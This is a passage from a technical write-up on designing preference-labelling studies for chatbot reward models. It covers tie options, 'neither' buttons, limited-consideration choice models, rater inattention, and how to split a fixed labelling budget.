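Unlike pairwise comparisons, an outside option such as a "neither" button lets the analyst measure rewards relative to the value of rejecting everything. If we set that value to zero,

P(neither) = 1 / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 1].

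Suppose a rater's rewards for two responses are 2 and 0 on one prompt, and −1 and −3 on another. In a forced choice, she would pick the better response 88% of the time on both prompts. With a "neither" button, she would reject both responses 11% of the time on the first prompt and 71% of the time on the second. The developer would learn that the second prompt needs better responses.

Choosing "neither" is an absolute judgement with a single level, whereas the anchored reward model in the previous section used two. Each rater has her own level, so a demanding rater is hard to distinguish from an easy-going one who dislikes these particular responses. A rater might also press "neither" because she considered none of the responses, which the next section discusses.

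Adding a "neither" button can change how people choose among the other options. *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (Dhar and Simonson, 2003) found that letting people choose nothing reduced the relative share of compromise options. If raters of AI responses behave similarly, some of those who pick Y from a forced menu of X, Y and Z would rather have picked nothing. This would violate Luce's choice axiom, which the formula above relies on, and make Y's share a less reliable sign of indifference about bluntness.

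A "neither" answer also gives no information about which response is better. On the second prompt, 1,000 raters would provide only about 295 comparisons. A two-step format avoids this by first asking which response is better and then whether that response is acceptable, so all 1,000 raters provide a comparison. In *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006) found that a two-step format gave similar estimates to the ordinary format with a no-choice option in two studies of consumer choice. Their simulation suggested that the two-step format was more efficient when people often chose nothing. Raters of AI responses might behave differently, for example by judging a response more kindly once they have picked it. A designer could check this by randomly assigning raters to the two formats.

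### Tie rates in existing data

Lee examined pairs of models in Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes for one model or the other. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched pairs, in which the better model won at most 60% of decisive votes. The tie rate tended to fall as the gap between the models grew, with a correlation of −0.575 across all pairs.

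*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker relationship. In about 160,000 Chatbot Arena votes, covering ordinary chats, web search and images, 30–40% were ties. In the main set of 106,000 votes, ties were about equally common whatever the gap between the models' ratings, except for the largest tenth of gaps, where they were 4–11% less common.

The tie models are compatible with a weak relationship between the tie rate and the gap between models when gaps are modest. With a tie parameter of 1, Davidson's model predicts that ties fall only from 33% for evenly matched models to 31% when the better model wins 73% of decisive votes. Lee's pairs had larger gaps, with the better model winning 82% of decisive votes in the median pair. If evenly matched models tie 21% of the time, Davidson's model predicts a tie rate of 17% at that gap and Rao and Kupper's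 predicts 15%, so neither fully explains the fall in ties in Lee's data.

Tang and colleagues argue that ties depend more on the prompt than on the models' relative strength. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. This makes sense because a strong model and a weak one will both answer an easy factual question correctly. A tie can therefore be an accurate judgment of two responses but weak evidence about the models that wrote them.

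Tie rates also vary between raters. In Zhao and colleagues' study, they ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. A ranking based on fewer decisive judgements may also be noisier.

### Dropping ties, splitting them or modelling them

Analysts who want to use a standard Bradley–Terry model usually drop ties or count a tie as half a vote for each response. Suppose every rater has a weight of 1 on bluntness and compares X with Y. The table shows the weight an analyst would estimate from a large dataset.

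| How ties arise | Drop ties | Count ties as half-votes |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Rao–Kupper, α = 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.90 |

Dropping ties is correct in Davidson's model, because offering a tie option doesn't change the odds of choosing X over Y. In Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties exaggerates the preference, because the remaining votes come from occasions when the rater perceived a large difference. Counting each tie as half a vote for X and half for Y makes the preference look too weak in both models.

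Even in Davidson's model, dropping ties changes how much each rater's opinion counts when raters differ. In the lopsided population, where 60% of raters have a weight of about +1.6 and 40% have a weight of −6, X and Y each win half of forced choices. With a tie parameter of 1, the larger group ties 27% of the time and the smaller group only 5%. X then wins just 45% of decisive votes, because raters with strong preferences tie less often and so cast a larger share of those votes. Some developers might want this weighting, but they should know that dropping ties introduces it.

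Lee measured how the treatment of ties affects comparisons between models. The margin is the better model's share of the vote minus one half. At the 10th percentile of pairs, where the models are more closely matched, the margin was 0.133 when Lee dropped ties and 0.105 when each tie counted as half a vote for each model. Lee calculates that detecting the difference would take 186 judgements with ties dropped and 300 with half-votes. The figure of 300 seems too high, because the calculation treats every vote as a full vote for one side, and half-votes vary less than that. Allowing for this gives about 235 judgements, of which 186 would be decisive, so half-votes would not increase the number of decisive judgements needed.

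Some evidence favours dropping ties when building leaderboards. Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems that normally move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. Ignoring ties improved predictions of later votes by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the system, even though those votes included ties. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help. But this may not hold for training reward models, because they score individual responses, and a tie on an easy question is good evidence that two responses are about equally good.

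Chen and colleagues tested ties in DPO on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. Ordinary DPO performed worse when they added pairs of nearly equal responses with one response labelled as the winner. They then based versions of DPO on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which push the implied reward difference towards zero when a pair is labelled as a tie. These versions used the same pairs without this loss in performance, and the trained models stayed closer to the original ones. However, the researchers chose the tied pairs with an automatic measure of translation quality or a model already trained by DPO, rather than using ties labelled by raters. They also fixed the tie parameters so that equally good responses would tie half the time, rather than estimating them from data.

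More recent results are mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for training video generators, uses a reward model with a tie-aware loss. The paper reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss often gives tied videos quite different rewards, while the tie-aware loss keeps them close together. *RENEW* (2026) learns to predict what happens in simulated puzzles, using preferences between pairs of predictions. It compared dropping ties with labelling them 0.5, which has the same effect as half-votes, and found only small, inconsistent differences. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties reduced one method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised another's from 0.078 to 0.085, and both differences were within the margin of error. The rater in these tests was a program that declared a tie only when two predictions were exactly equally accurate, so the results may not apply to people, whose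 ties are more ambiguous.

### Costs of the extra buttons

A tie is an easy answer for a rater who doesn't want to read two long responses. To detect this, the designer can include a few pairs in which one response is clearly worse and check how often each rater calls those a tie. A minimum viewing time, such as the ten seconds per pair that Zhao and colleagues required, gives raters less reason to skip the reading. A separate "cannot tell" button lets raters who lack the knowledge to judge say so instead of claiming that the responses are equal.

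Ties also reduce the number of decisive labels, but not always the information in the dataset. Suppose raters call a tie on a third of close pairs. In Davidson's model, estimating a weak preference then takes 50% more judgements than it would with forced choices. In Rao and Kupper's model it takes about 16% fewer, because raters who perceive almost no difference stop guessing, which makes the remaining decisive labels more reliable. A designer who doesn't know which model is closer to the truth can ask every rater for a winner and then ask whether it was close.

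Raters who differ only in how readily they call ties can also look like different preference types. Suppose every rater has a weight of 1 on bluntness. Half never call a tie, while the other half have a tie parameter of 3 and call X and Y a tie 57% of the time. Linked judgements would show two stable groups, and an analyst who assumed a single tie parameter would probably conclude that one group had strong preferences and the other was nearly indifferent.

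Comparing the groups' decisive votes can reveal this mistake. In Davidson's model, both groups choose X in 73% of their decisive votes, since the tie parameter doesn't affect those odds. If the second group really cared less about bluntness, its decisive votes would be closer to 50–50. This check is less clear-cut in Rao and Kupper's model because a higher threshold makes a rater's decisive votes more one-sided.

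The analyst can also give each rater a separate tie parameter, but this takes many judgements per rater. If a rater calls ties 30% of the time, an estimate of that rate from ten judgements has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With so few judgements, the analyst would have to assume that raters' tie parameters follow a common distribution and estimate its average and spread.

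## Telling limited consideration apart from preference

Raters chose the blunt response X 44% of the time, the in-between response Y 12% of the time and the gentle response Z 44% of the time. Two opposed preference types could explain these shares, but so could limited consideration. Suppose every rater is indifferent between the three responses and always notices X and Z, but notices Y only 35% of the time, perhaps because it is at the bottom of a long page. Raters who notice Y choose it one time in three, so its share is 0.35 × 1/3, or 12%, and X and Z split the rest equally.

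A developer would want to know which explanation is right, because two preference types would justify separate blunt and gentle modes, whereas if raters are overlooking responses, the rating page needs a better layout.

Showing raters X and Y without Z tells these two populations apart:

| Menu | Two opposed types who read everything | Indifferent raters who notice Y 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|
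| X, Y and Z | 44%, 12%, 44% | 44%, 12%, 44% |
| X and Y | 50%, 50% | 82%, 18% |
| Y and Z | 50%, 50% | 18%, 82% |
| X and Z | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

About ten raters comparing X with Y are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors.

### The same responses in different menus

To check for limited consideration, a designer should therefore show the same responses in menus of different sizes and assign raters to the menus at random. This design can also measure a mixture of the two explanations. Suppose Y gets 12% of the choices from the menu of three and wins 40% of its comparisons with X. If the opposed types are equally common, raters who notice Y choose it over X half the time, so 80% of all raters must notice it. If 80% also notice it in the menu of three, its share among those raters is 12% / 80%, or about 15%. That corresponds to weights on bluntness of about +1.7 and −1.7,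 rather than +2 and −2.

The calculation assumes that raters are as likely to notice Y in a pair as in a menu of three, which is doubtful because a response is harder to overlook in a pair. If indifferent raters overlooked Y only in the larger menu, Y would win half of its comparisons with X, as it would in the split population. The designer could then try to tell the two populations apart with three responses that barely differ, with bluntness values of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Opposed types would choose the middle response 33% of the time. Indifferent raters would still choose it only 12% of the time, provided that it was as easy to overlook as Y.

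This works only if the dataset records the menu of options shown for each judgement. Converting rankings into pairwise labels, a practice Halpern and colleagues describe, erases that record. An X–Y label taken from a ranking of three looks the same as one from a direct comparison of X and Y, but the rater is more likely to have overlooked Y in the ranking. Pooling the two kinds of label hides the difference the designer was trying to measure.

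### Measuring attention from missing answers

Economists have proved how much an analyst can learn from choices alone under various assumptions about noticing. One of the simplest models comes from Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*. A person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and chooses the best option that she has noticed. If she notices nothing, she takes a default action, such as leaving a shop without buying anything. She therefore chooses a with probability

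γ(a) × [product of 1 − γ(b) over every option b on the menu that she prefers to a].

Suppose all raters prefer Y to X and X to Z. They notice X 80% of the time, Y 40% and Z 50%, and leave the question blank if they notice none of the responses.

| Menu | X | Y | Z | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 48% | 40% | – | 12% |
| X and Z | 80% | – | 10% | 10% |
| Y and Z | – | 40% | 30% | 30% |
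| X, Y and Z | 48% | 40% | 6% | 6% |

An analyst who sees only this table can recover all three probabilities and the order of preference. The argument, which Manzini and Mariotti (2012) set out in an earlier version of the paper, begins with the missing answers. Let N(XY) be the share of raters who don't answer when the menu is X and Y. This happens only when a rater misses both responses, so

N(XY) = (1 − γ(X)) × (1 − γ(Y)),

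and the same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the shares for the two menus that contain X gives

N(XY) × N(XZ) = (1 − γ(X))² × (1 − γ(Y)) × (1 − γ(Z)) = (1 − γ(X))² × N(YZ).

The analyst can solve this for the probability of noticing X:

γ(X) = 1 − √[N(XY) × N(XZ) / N(YZ)] = 1 − √(0.12 × 0.10 / 0.30) = 0.8.

The same steps give 0.4 for Y and 0.5 for Z.

The analyst finds the order of preference by removing one response at a time from the menu and comparing the shares of the others. Removing a response can raise the shares only of responses that raters like less, because a rater who noticed a better one would not have chosen the removed response. Removing X from the menu of three leaves Y's share at 40%, while removing Y raises X's share from 48% to 80%, so raters prefer Y to X. Removing Z changes neither of the other shares, so Z ranks last and Y ranks first, even though raters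 choose X more often than Y.

This precision depends on strong assumptions. Everybody must have the same order of preference and always choose the one they prefer among the responses they notice. The data can contradict this, because in the model only one of any two responses can affect the other's share, whereas in the split population removing X raises Y's share and removing Y raises X's. The probability of noticing a response must also stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if it could vary freely between menus, the model would fit any data.

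A "neither" button is an imperfect substitute for the default, because raters may also press it when they have read both responses and dislike them. Researchers can check for this by also showing each response on its own. Suppose raters press "neither" for 20% of judgements of X alone and 60% of judgements of Y alone. If they press it only when they notice nothing, they should press it for 12% of judgements of the pair. If demanding raters are rejecting bad responses, the same people will tend to reject both, and the figure could be as high as 20%. Skipped or timed-out questions are probably closer to the model's default.

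### Weaker assumptions about noticing

Other models make weaker assumptions about how people notice options and recover less about their preferences. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes only that removing an option a person hadn't noticed does not change what she notices. Suppose a rater is given responses A, B and C in that order, but her screen fits only two. She chooses A. When the designer removes B, C moves up the screen and she chooses C. Because removing B changed her choice, she must have noticed B the first time. She chose A anyway, so she prefers A to B.

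The analyst cannot tell from her choices where she ranks C. She may like C best and have missed it when it was off the screen, or she may like it least and have missed A in the smaller menu. If removing an unchosen response never changed her choice, the analyst would learn nothing about her preferences, because she might have read every response or only the one she chose.

The method can still correct mistakes that seem hard to avoid. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket customer who visits only the first aisle. She prefers product x to product y, but the shop moves x to the second aisle whenever y is in stock, so she never buys x when y is available. An observer would naturally conclude that she prefers y. But when all four of the shop's products are available, she buys z. When y sells out, she switches to x, so she must prefer z to y. When z sells out as well, she switches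 to the fourth product, so she must prefer x to z, and therefore x to y.

People's attention also varies from one occasion to the next. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by assuming that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. Under this assumption, if a person chooses A less often when B is removed, they prefer A to B.

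The proof splits A's original share into cases where she considered both A and B and chose A, and cases where she chose A without considering B. After B is removed, she considers every set without B at least as often as before, so the second part cannot be larger than A's new share. If A's original share was larger than its new one, the first part must be above zero, so she sometimes considered both and chose A.

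Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with a shopper whose phone, tablet and laptop show one, two and three search results. She likes C best, then A, then B. She chooses A 50% of the time from the full menu but only 15% of the time when B is unavailable, because C then moves up the results and she sees it more often. The method correctly reveals that she prefers A to B, but not where C ranks. A more specific attention model, in which each possible consideration set has a fixed weight, also fits her choices, but it implies that C is her least favourite. So an analyst who assumes the wrong kind of inattention can fit the data perfectly and still get the preferences wrong.

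A fall of this kind is also evidence against an explanation based only on preference types. If raters read every response, removing one takes away a competitor, so no other response can lose votes, whatever the mix of types. But the absence of a fall does not establish that raters read everything. Cattaneo and colleagues show that any shares produced by a mixture of types with full attention are also compatible with their model of limited attention, in which everyone has the same preferences. For example, if each rater read only one response, chosen at random with suitable probabilities, the shares could match every figure for the split population in the first table. The comparison of X with Y therefore rules out a fixed 35% chance of noticing Y, but not every form of inattention.

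### Changing the quality of a response

The designer can also make a response better or worse instead of removing it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) prove in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* that the resulting changes in choices can identify both preferences and consideration probabilities in two widely used types of model. In the first, people either take a default without looking further or compare all the options. In the second, they notice each option independently, with a probability that depends on that option's own characteristics.

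Suppose a rater is given two responses and accepts the top one unless something prompts her to read the other. She reads the bottom response 40% of the time when the two are equally good, and 80% of the time when the top one is noticeably worse.

| Change | Second response's share if raters read both | Second response's share if raters often stop at the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Second response improves by 1 | 73% | 29% |
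| First response gets worse by 1 | 73% | 58% |

When raters read both responses, their choice depends only on the difference in quality, so improving the second response has the same effect as making the first worse by the same amount. When raters often stop at the first response, improving the second raises its share of choices by only 9 percentage points. Making the first worse raises that share by 38 points, because raters also become twice as likely to read the second.

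Preference types do not produce this asymmetry. Some types may care more than others about the change in quality, but for each type the two changes have the same effect, so they have the same effect on average. The test is therefore unusually well suited to separating types from limited consideration. The designer needs a change that is equally large for either response, such as inserting the same factual error. In shops, price changes serve this purpose, but chatbot responses have no obvious equivalent. For models in which people notice options independently, the analyst also needs menus with one option missing.

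Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method in a lab experiment where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. Using only the choices, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available and what participants preferred. The experimenters controlled availability, so the experiment tested the estimation method, not whether people notice goods in the way the model assumes.

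They also applied the method to American prescription drug insurance, where more than 90% of people keep the same plan from year to year. If people stay because changing plans is burdensome, moving them automatically to a cheaper plan would achieve little, since most would opt out. The estimates instead suggested a high degree of inattention. Moving only the people who would save at least $300 had large benefits, while moving everyone had almost no benefit on average.

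### Types and consideration together

A rater's type may also affect what she notices. Someone who wants blunt comments might stop reading as soon as she finds one. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) allows any relationship between preferences and consideration. It assumes only that each person considers at least a known number of options, which must be two or more.

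If each rater considers at least two of three responses, she always chooses her favourite or her second favourite. Suppose 12% of raters choose response Y and 44% choose each of the other two. Y could be everybody's favourite, if 88% of raters overlooked it, or nobody's, if the 12% who chose it each overlooked the response they liked best. The data give only a range for most quantities, and the share of raters who like Y best could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Adding pairwise comparisons would narrow this range, because a rater who considers at least two responses must consider both members of a pair.

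The ranges can be informative when people's circumstances vary more. Barseghyan and colleagues studied how households chose car insurance deductibles, the amounts a household pays before the insurer does. They found that more than three in four households made choices that did not fit full consideration, so these households must have considered only some of the available deductibles.

An analyst needs more information to get exact answers rather than ranges. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) shows that a variable that affects how much people like an option, but not whether they consider it, can identify the distribution of preferences, including in cases where consideration depends on preferences. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) combines varied preferences with the attention condition of Cattaneo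 and colleagues. It requires the mix of preferences to stay the same across menus, which yields restrictions that an analyst can test even if raters have seen only some of the possible menus.

| Source | Assumption about noticing | Data needed | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzini and Mariotti | Fixed, independent probability for each option | Choices and missing answers from several menus | The full order of preference and all noticing probabilities |
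| Masatlioglu and colleagues | Removing an unnoticed option changes nothing | One person's choices before and after removing an option | Parts of the order, and some of what she noticed |
| Cattaneo and colleagues | Removing an option makes no remaining set less likely | Shares before and after removing an option | Parts of the order |
| Abaluck and Adams-Prassl | Default or everything, or independent noticing | Changes in quality, and for independent noticing also menus with one option missing | Preferences and consideration probabilities |
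| Barseghyan and colleagues | Known minimum number of options | Choices and the characteristics of people and options | A range for the distribution of preferences |

For a dataset of chatbot responses, randomly removing one response from some menus is probably the most useful starting point, because most of these methods can use the resulting data.

### Missing a feature of a response

Changing the menu of responses helps less when raters look at every response but miss something inside one. Suppose a user asks about a medicine. Response A gives the right dose, while B gives the wrong one in its fourth paragraph. A careful rater would prefer A by 2 points of reward and choose it 88% of the time. But most raters skim, so A wins only 55% of comparisons.

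Xing describes such judgements with the formula

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × d,

where d is the reward difference that a rater would see after careful reading, β is the attention multiplier and η is a default. The default covers anything that shifts choices without depending on d, such as a habit of picking the first response. Xing motivates the formula with a theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it, but treats it as an approximation rather than deriving it fully from the theory.

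A win rate of 55% means that the log-odds are 0.2, which has many possible explanations:

| Explanation | Default η | Multiplier β | Reward difference d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is very slightly better | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, but most raters miss the error | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| The responses are equal, and raters favour the first one | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| B is better, but a strong default favours A | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 |

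More labels would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Linking repeated judgements doesn't help either. In every row, a rater has a 55% chance of choosing A each time, so she gives the same answer twice with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%.

Comparing many pairs does not solve the problem if the default can differ between pairs. Any rewards, including ones that reverse the true order, will fit perfectly if the analyst sets η for each pair to the observed log-odds minus β × d. Even if the analyst knows that every default is zero, any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair will fit with suitable multipliers. The analyst can then learn from the labels which response in each pair is better, but not by how much.

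Low attention also means that more labels are needed when the analyst only wants to know which response is better. With a multiplier of 1, about 7 labels are enough for A's lead to reach two standard errors, but with a multiplier of 0.1 it takes about 400. For small differences, the number of labels grows with 1/β². Xing therefore argues that tools to help human raters are valuable insofar as they raise the attention multiplier on the comparisons that matter.

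### A cycle test on Chatbot Arena votes

If the attention multiplier is the same for every pair and there is no default, inattention shrinks all the rewards by the same factor and keeps their order. The estimated order can change when the multipliers differ between pairs. In an example by Xing, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With moderate values for the multipliers, the first response beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the second beats the third 88% of the time. The majority favors the better response in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model gives the second response a reward of about 1.1 and the first about 1.0, because the second wins so heavily against the third.

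These win rates also give a reason to doubt the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds of the first response beating the third equal the log-odds of the first beating the second plus the log-odds of the second beating the third. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the observed value is 0.4. Xing proves that a single set of rewards can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

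Xing applied this test to the Chatbot Arena votes described in the introduction, treating each language model as one item. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (measured by weighted sums of squares) was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

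A single score per model does not fully explain the votes, but it comes very close. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and Xing estimates that without sampling noise the loss would be about 0.0013 bits. The result also depends on how the analyst treats ties. When Xing counted them as half-votes, the loss beyond sampling noise was no longer significant at the 5% level.

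The test also cannot show that inattention is the cause, because the votes come from many raters and prompts, and a mix of preference types can produce the same pattern. In the lopsided population from the section on anonymous labels, X and Y split their comparisons evenly, as do Y and Z, so X and Z should too. But X wins 58% of its comparisons with Z, even though all of these raters read everything.

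Passing the test would not prove that raters were attentive either. If everyone gave a fixed bonus to responses in a familiar format, the log-odds would still add up correctly around every loop. The bonus would become part of the fitted rewards, and a developer would train the chatbot to use that format.

### Response times and gaze

An analyst needs information beyond the choice itself to tell apart a small difference and a large one that raters missed. Xing looked for this information in the visual task mentioned in the introduction, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle.

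A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, hundreds of times more than the choice did. That is still little compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss, so an analyst would have to combine many response times to learn much about the size of the difference within one pair.

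The experiment also measured how much attention-like differences between people can matter. The same quality gap changed the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. Eyesight and effort may explain some of this, because the multiplier combines everything that affects how strongly a person responds to a real difference.

In the eye-tracking data, one extra second spent looking at a bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, holding the difference in quality fixed. That is about as much as one full step in quality. People may look longer at a bar because they have already started to favour it, so this association does not show that looking changed their choices. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl warn that eye-tracking and search records in consumer research measure inputs to attention, so an analyst should use them to predict whether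 someone considered an option, not as proof that she did.

Response times may be harder to interpret when people read chatbot responses. A rater who finds two answers equally good might hesitate, while one who has missed a wrong dose in one of them might choose quickly because the choice seems easy. If so, when raters split evenly, fast choices would suggest that they missed a difference, and slow choices would suggest that they found the answers about equally good. This is plausible, but a designer would have to test it on pairs with known errors. Reading speeds also vary, so the analyst should compare each rater's times with that rater's usual speed.

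### Designing comparisons that reveal inattention

The designer can also change the comparison in ways that affect the default, the multiplier or the reward difference separately. In the medicine example, suppose the designer swaps the order of the responses, highlights the dose in both, or makes B's dose much more dangerous, which adds 2 to the reward difference. The table shows how often A would win under three of the explanations for its original 55%.

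| Version of the comparison | A is very slightly better | Most raters miss the error | Raters favour the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with A first | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| A second | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| Dose highlighted in both | 55% | 88% | 55% |
| B's dose much more dangerous | 90% | 60% | 90% |

Each version should go to a random group of raters, so that nobody remembers an earlier version and the groups are comparable.

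**Display order.** Suppose A wins 69% of comparisons when it is shown first and 40% when it is shown second, which correspond to log-odds of 0.8 and −0.4. Their average, 0.2, is the part that does not depend on order, and half their difference, 0.6, is the advantage of being first. Randomising the order without recording it would prevent a systematic advantage for A, but the analyst could not measure the advantage of being first. The order-swapped repeats described earlier can also show which raters always click on the same side.

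Randomizing the order of responses also helps with larger menus. If the indifferent raters overlook Y only because it is always at the bottom, shuffling would bring all three shares to 33%, while the split population's shares would stay at 44%, 12% and 44%. Shuffling would not help if raters overlook Y for another reason, such as a dull opening sentence. It also can't detect defaults that depend on the response itself rather than its position, such as a fondness for confident language.

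Highlighting a difference between two responses, such as a dose, should change what raters notice without changing the quality of either response. If response A's win rate rises from 55% to 82%, the log-odds rise from 0.2 to 1.5, so the multiplier on the reward difference is 7.5 times as large, assuming there is no default. The analyst still does not know the true reward difference unless highlighting leads every rater to pay full attention. Highlighting may also suggest to raters that the dose should decide their answer. The analyst can check for this by highlighting a harmless difference for another group and seeing whether their choices also shift.

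**Quality.** Making a hidden error worse changes the reward difference but, ideally, not how likely raters are to notice the error. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle rely on this kind of variable. If the win rate barely moves when a mildly wrong dose becomes a lethal one, raters are either missing the number or do not know enough to judge it. Highlighting the dose can help separate these possibilities, because it would not help a rater who had already read the dose and thought it was normal. Raters may notice an extreme number more easily, so the two doses should look similar on the page.

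A rating page can keep inspection logs, which record whether a rater scrolled to the end of a response or opened a collapsed section. These logs are good evidence that a rater missed a feature. For example, a rater who never opened the section that gives the dose cannot have compared the responses on dose. The logs are weaker evidence that a rater noticed a feature, since she may have scrolled past it without reading. Collapsing text also makes it harder to read, which might cause some of the inattention the designer wants to measure.

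Researchers have tried some related checks on judgements of AI responses. In the repeated PRISM judgements described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same response 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The chatbot had only repeated the user's prompt, and the rater presumably had not read the response carefully the first time. They also ran a small survey with slightly reworded prompts, in which about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content. They note that more widely used datasets lack the repeats, rewordings or timing data needed for such checks. The study of similarity ratings mentioned earlier also reversed the display order when it repeated its questions, but it did not measure which response people preferred.

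Consistency checks catch raters whose attention varies, but a rater who never reads beyond the third paragraph will always miss a wrong dose stated later in the response, so her answers will be consistent. To identify such a rater, the designer has to move the error to the first paragraph, highlight it or make it worse, and see whether her choices change.

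## Dividing a fixed labelling budget

A developer that asks each rater for more judgements can afford fewer raters, and one that shows the same prompt to more people can afford fewer prompts. A design therefore has to settle the number of raters m, the number of judgements per rater n, the menu size l, the share of comparisons that all raters see, and the number of distinct prompts. If a rater needs time f to get started and time c for each response on the screen, the design costs

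total time = m × (f + n × l × c).

The number of prompts a fixed budget can cover depends on how many raters judge each one. Suppose 600 raters give 20 judgements each, five of them on shared comparisons. That leaves 9,000 judgements, which could cover 9,000 prompts with one rater each or 900 prompts with ten raters each.

### Four ways to spend 12,000 judgements

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 pairwise judgements. In the population, 90% of raters have a weight of +2 on bluntness, and the other 10%, the gentle raters, have a weight of −2. The developer wants to know how often raters choose the blunt response X over the in-between response Y, how common gentle raters are, and what gentle raters think of 15 other features, such as length and humour. The table gives approximate standard errors in percentage points. The first column of results assumes that the developer spends the whole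 budget on pairs like X and Y.

| Raters × judgements | Overall win rate of X | Share of gentle raters | Gentle raters' choices on each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 × 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | cannot be estimated |
| 6,000 × 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 13 |
| 2,000 × 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 600 × 20 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

For a fixed number of answers, the overall win rate can be estimated more precisely when more raters share the work. Answers from one rater resemble each other, so 12,000 answers from 600 people give only about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

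Using many raters also gives a more precise estimate of the share of gentle raters, even when the analyst classifies individual raters badly. Suppose the true share is 10%. If 20 judgements per rater are enough to classify almost everybody correctly, the standard error with 600 raters is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 600), or 1.2 percentage points. With 6,000 raters giving two judgements each, one of the two can be an anchor with a known error rate of 12%. About 19.6% of raters then give the gentle answer on the anchor, with a standard error of 0.51 points. Correcting for misclassification means dividing by 1 − 2 × 0.12, which raises the standard error to 0.7 points.

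But each of those 6,000 raters has only one answer left after the anchor. Spread over 15 features, that makes 400 answers per feature. About 40 of these come from gentle raters, and the analyst can't reliably tell which 40 from a single anchor. With 600 raters, everyone can answer five anchors and one question on each feature. That gives 60 answers per feature from gentle raters, and the analyst knows which ones they are. The analyst can also check whether raters who like long responses also like humour, which requires answers about both features from the same raters.

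The standard error of 0.7 percentage points also depends on knowing the anchor's error rate. If the true rate is 14% and the analyst assumes 12%, the estimated share of gentle raters is 12.1% instead of 10%. Recruiting more raters would not reduce this bias, which is three times the standard error.

### What the sample-size theorems imply

An error bound by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, seems to favour one judgement per rater. It limits the gap between a reward model's loss on the collected data and its loss across the whole population. When there are many raters, the bound is approximately

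√[2g × (W/n + B) / m],

where W is the average variance of the loss within a rater, B is the variance of the average loss between raters, and g depends on the confidence level. More judgements per rater shrink only the W term. If m is fixed, some error remains however large n becomes, and if m × n is fixed, the bound is smallest at n = 1.

This is the same arithmetic as in the first column of the table, and it doesn't show whether the data can separate types. Barreto and colleagues let the same rater be drawn more than once, so some linked judgements eventually appear even at n = 1. But if the developer recruits from millions of people, hardly any rater will be drawn twice.

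Their experiments used linked judgements. They trained a reward model on 60,829 comparisons labelled by synthetic raters, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text. The model learned a set of shared features, and about 30 judgements were then enough to fit a new user's weights. Accuracy improved as the training data included more raters. The synthetic raters never made mistakes, so fitting a real person's weights would probably take more than 30 judgements.

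Results from Ge and colleagues let us compare the designs under a linear model. Suppose there are ten features, and raters' weight vectors all have length one and are spread evenly over all directions. The weight on bluntness then has a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.1 across raters. The table shows the standard errors of Ge and colleagues' simple estimators. The last row uses an average over all pairs of answers from the same rater.

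| Raters × judgements | Average weight on bluntness | Mean square of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 × 1 | 0.016 | not identifiable |
| 6,000 × 2 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| 600 × 20 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

Each rater's twenty answers form 190 pairs, so 600 raters give 114,000 pairs, compared with 6,000 in the two-answer design. Although the pairs overlap, they cut the error in the mean square by almost two-thirds, while the error in the average rises by only a quarter. Two judgements per rater are enough for identifiability, but a poor use of this budget if the developer cares about the spread of opinion.

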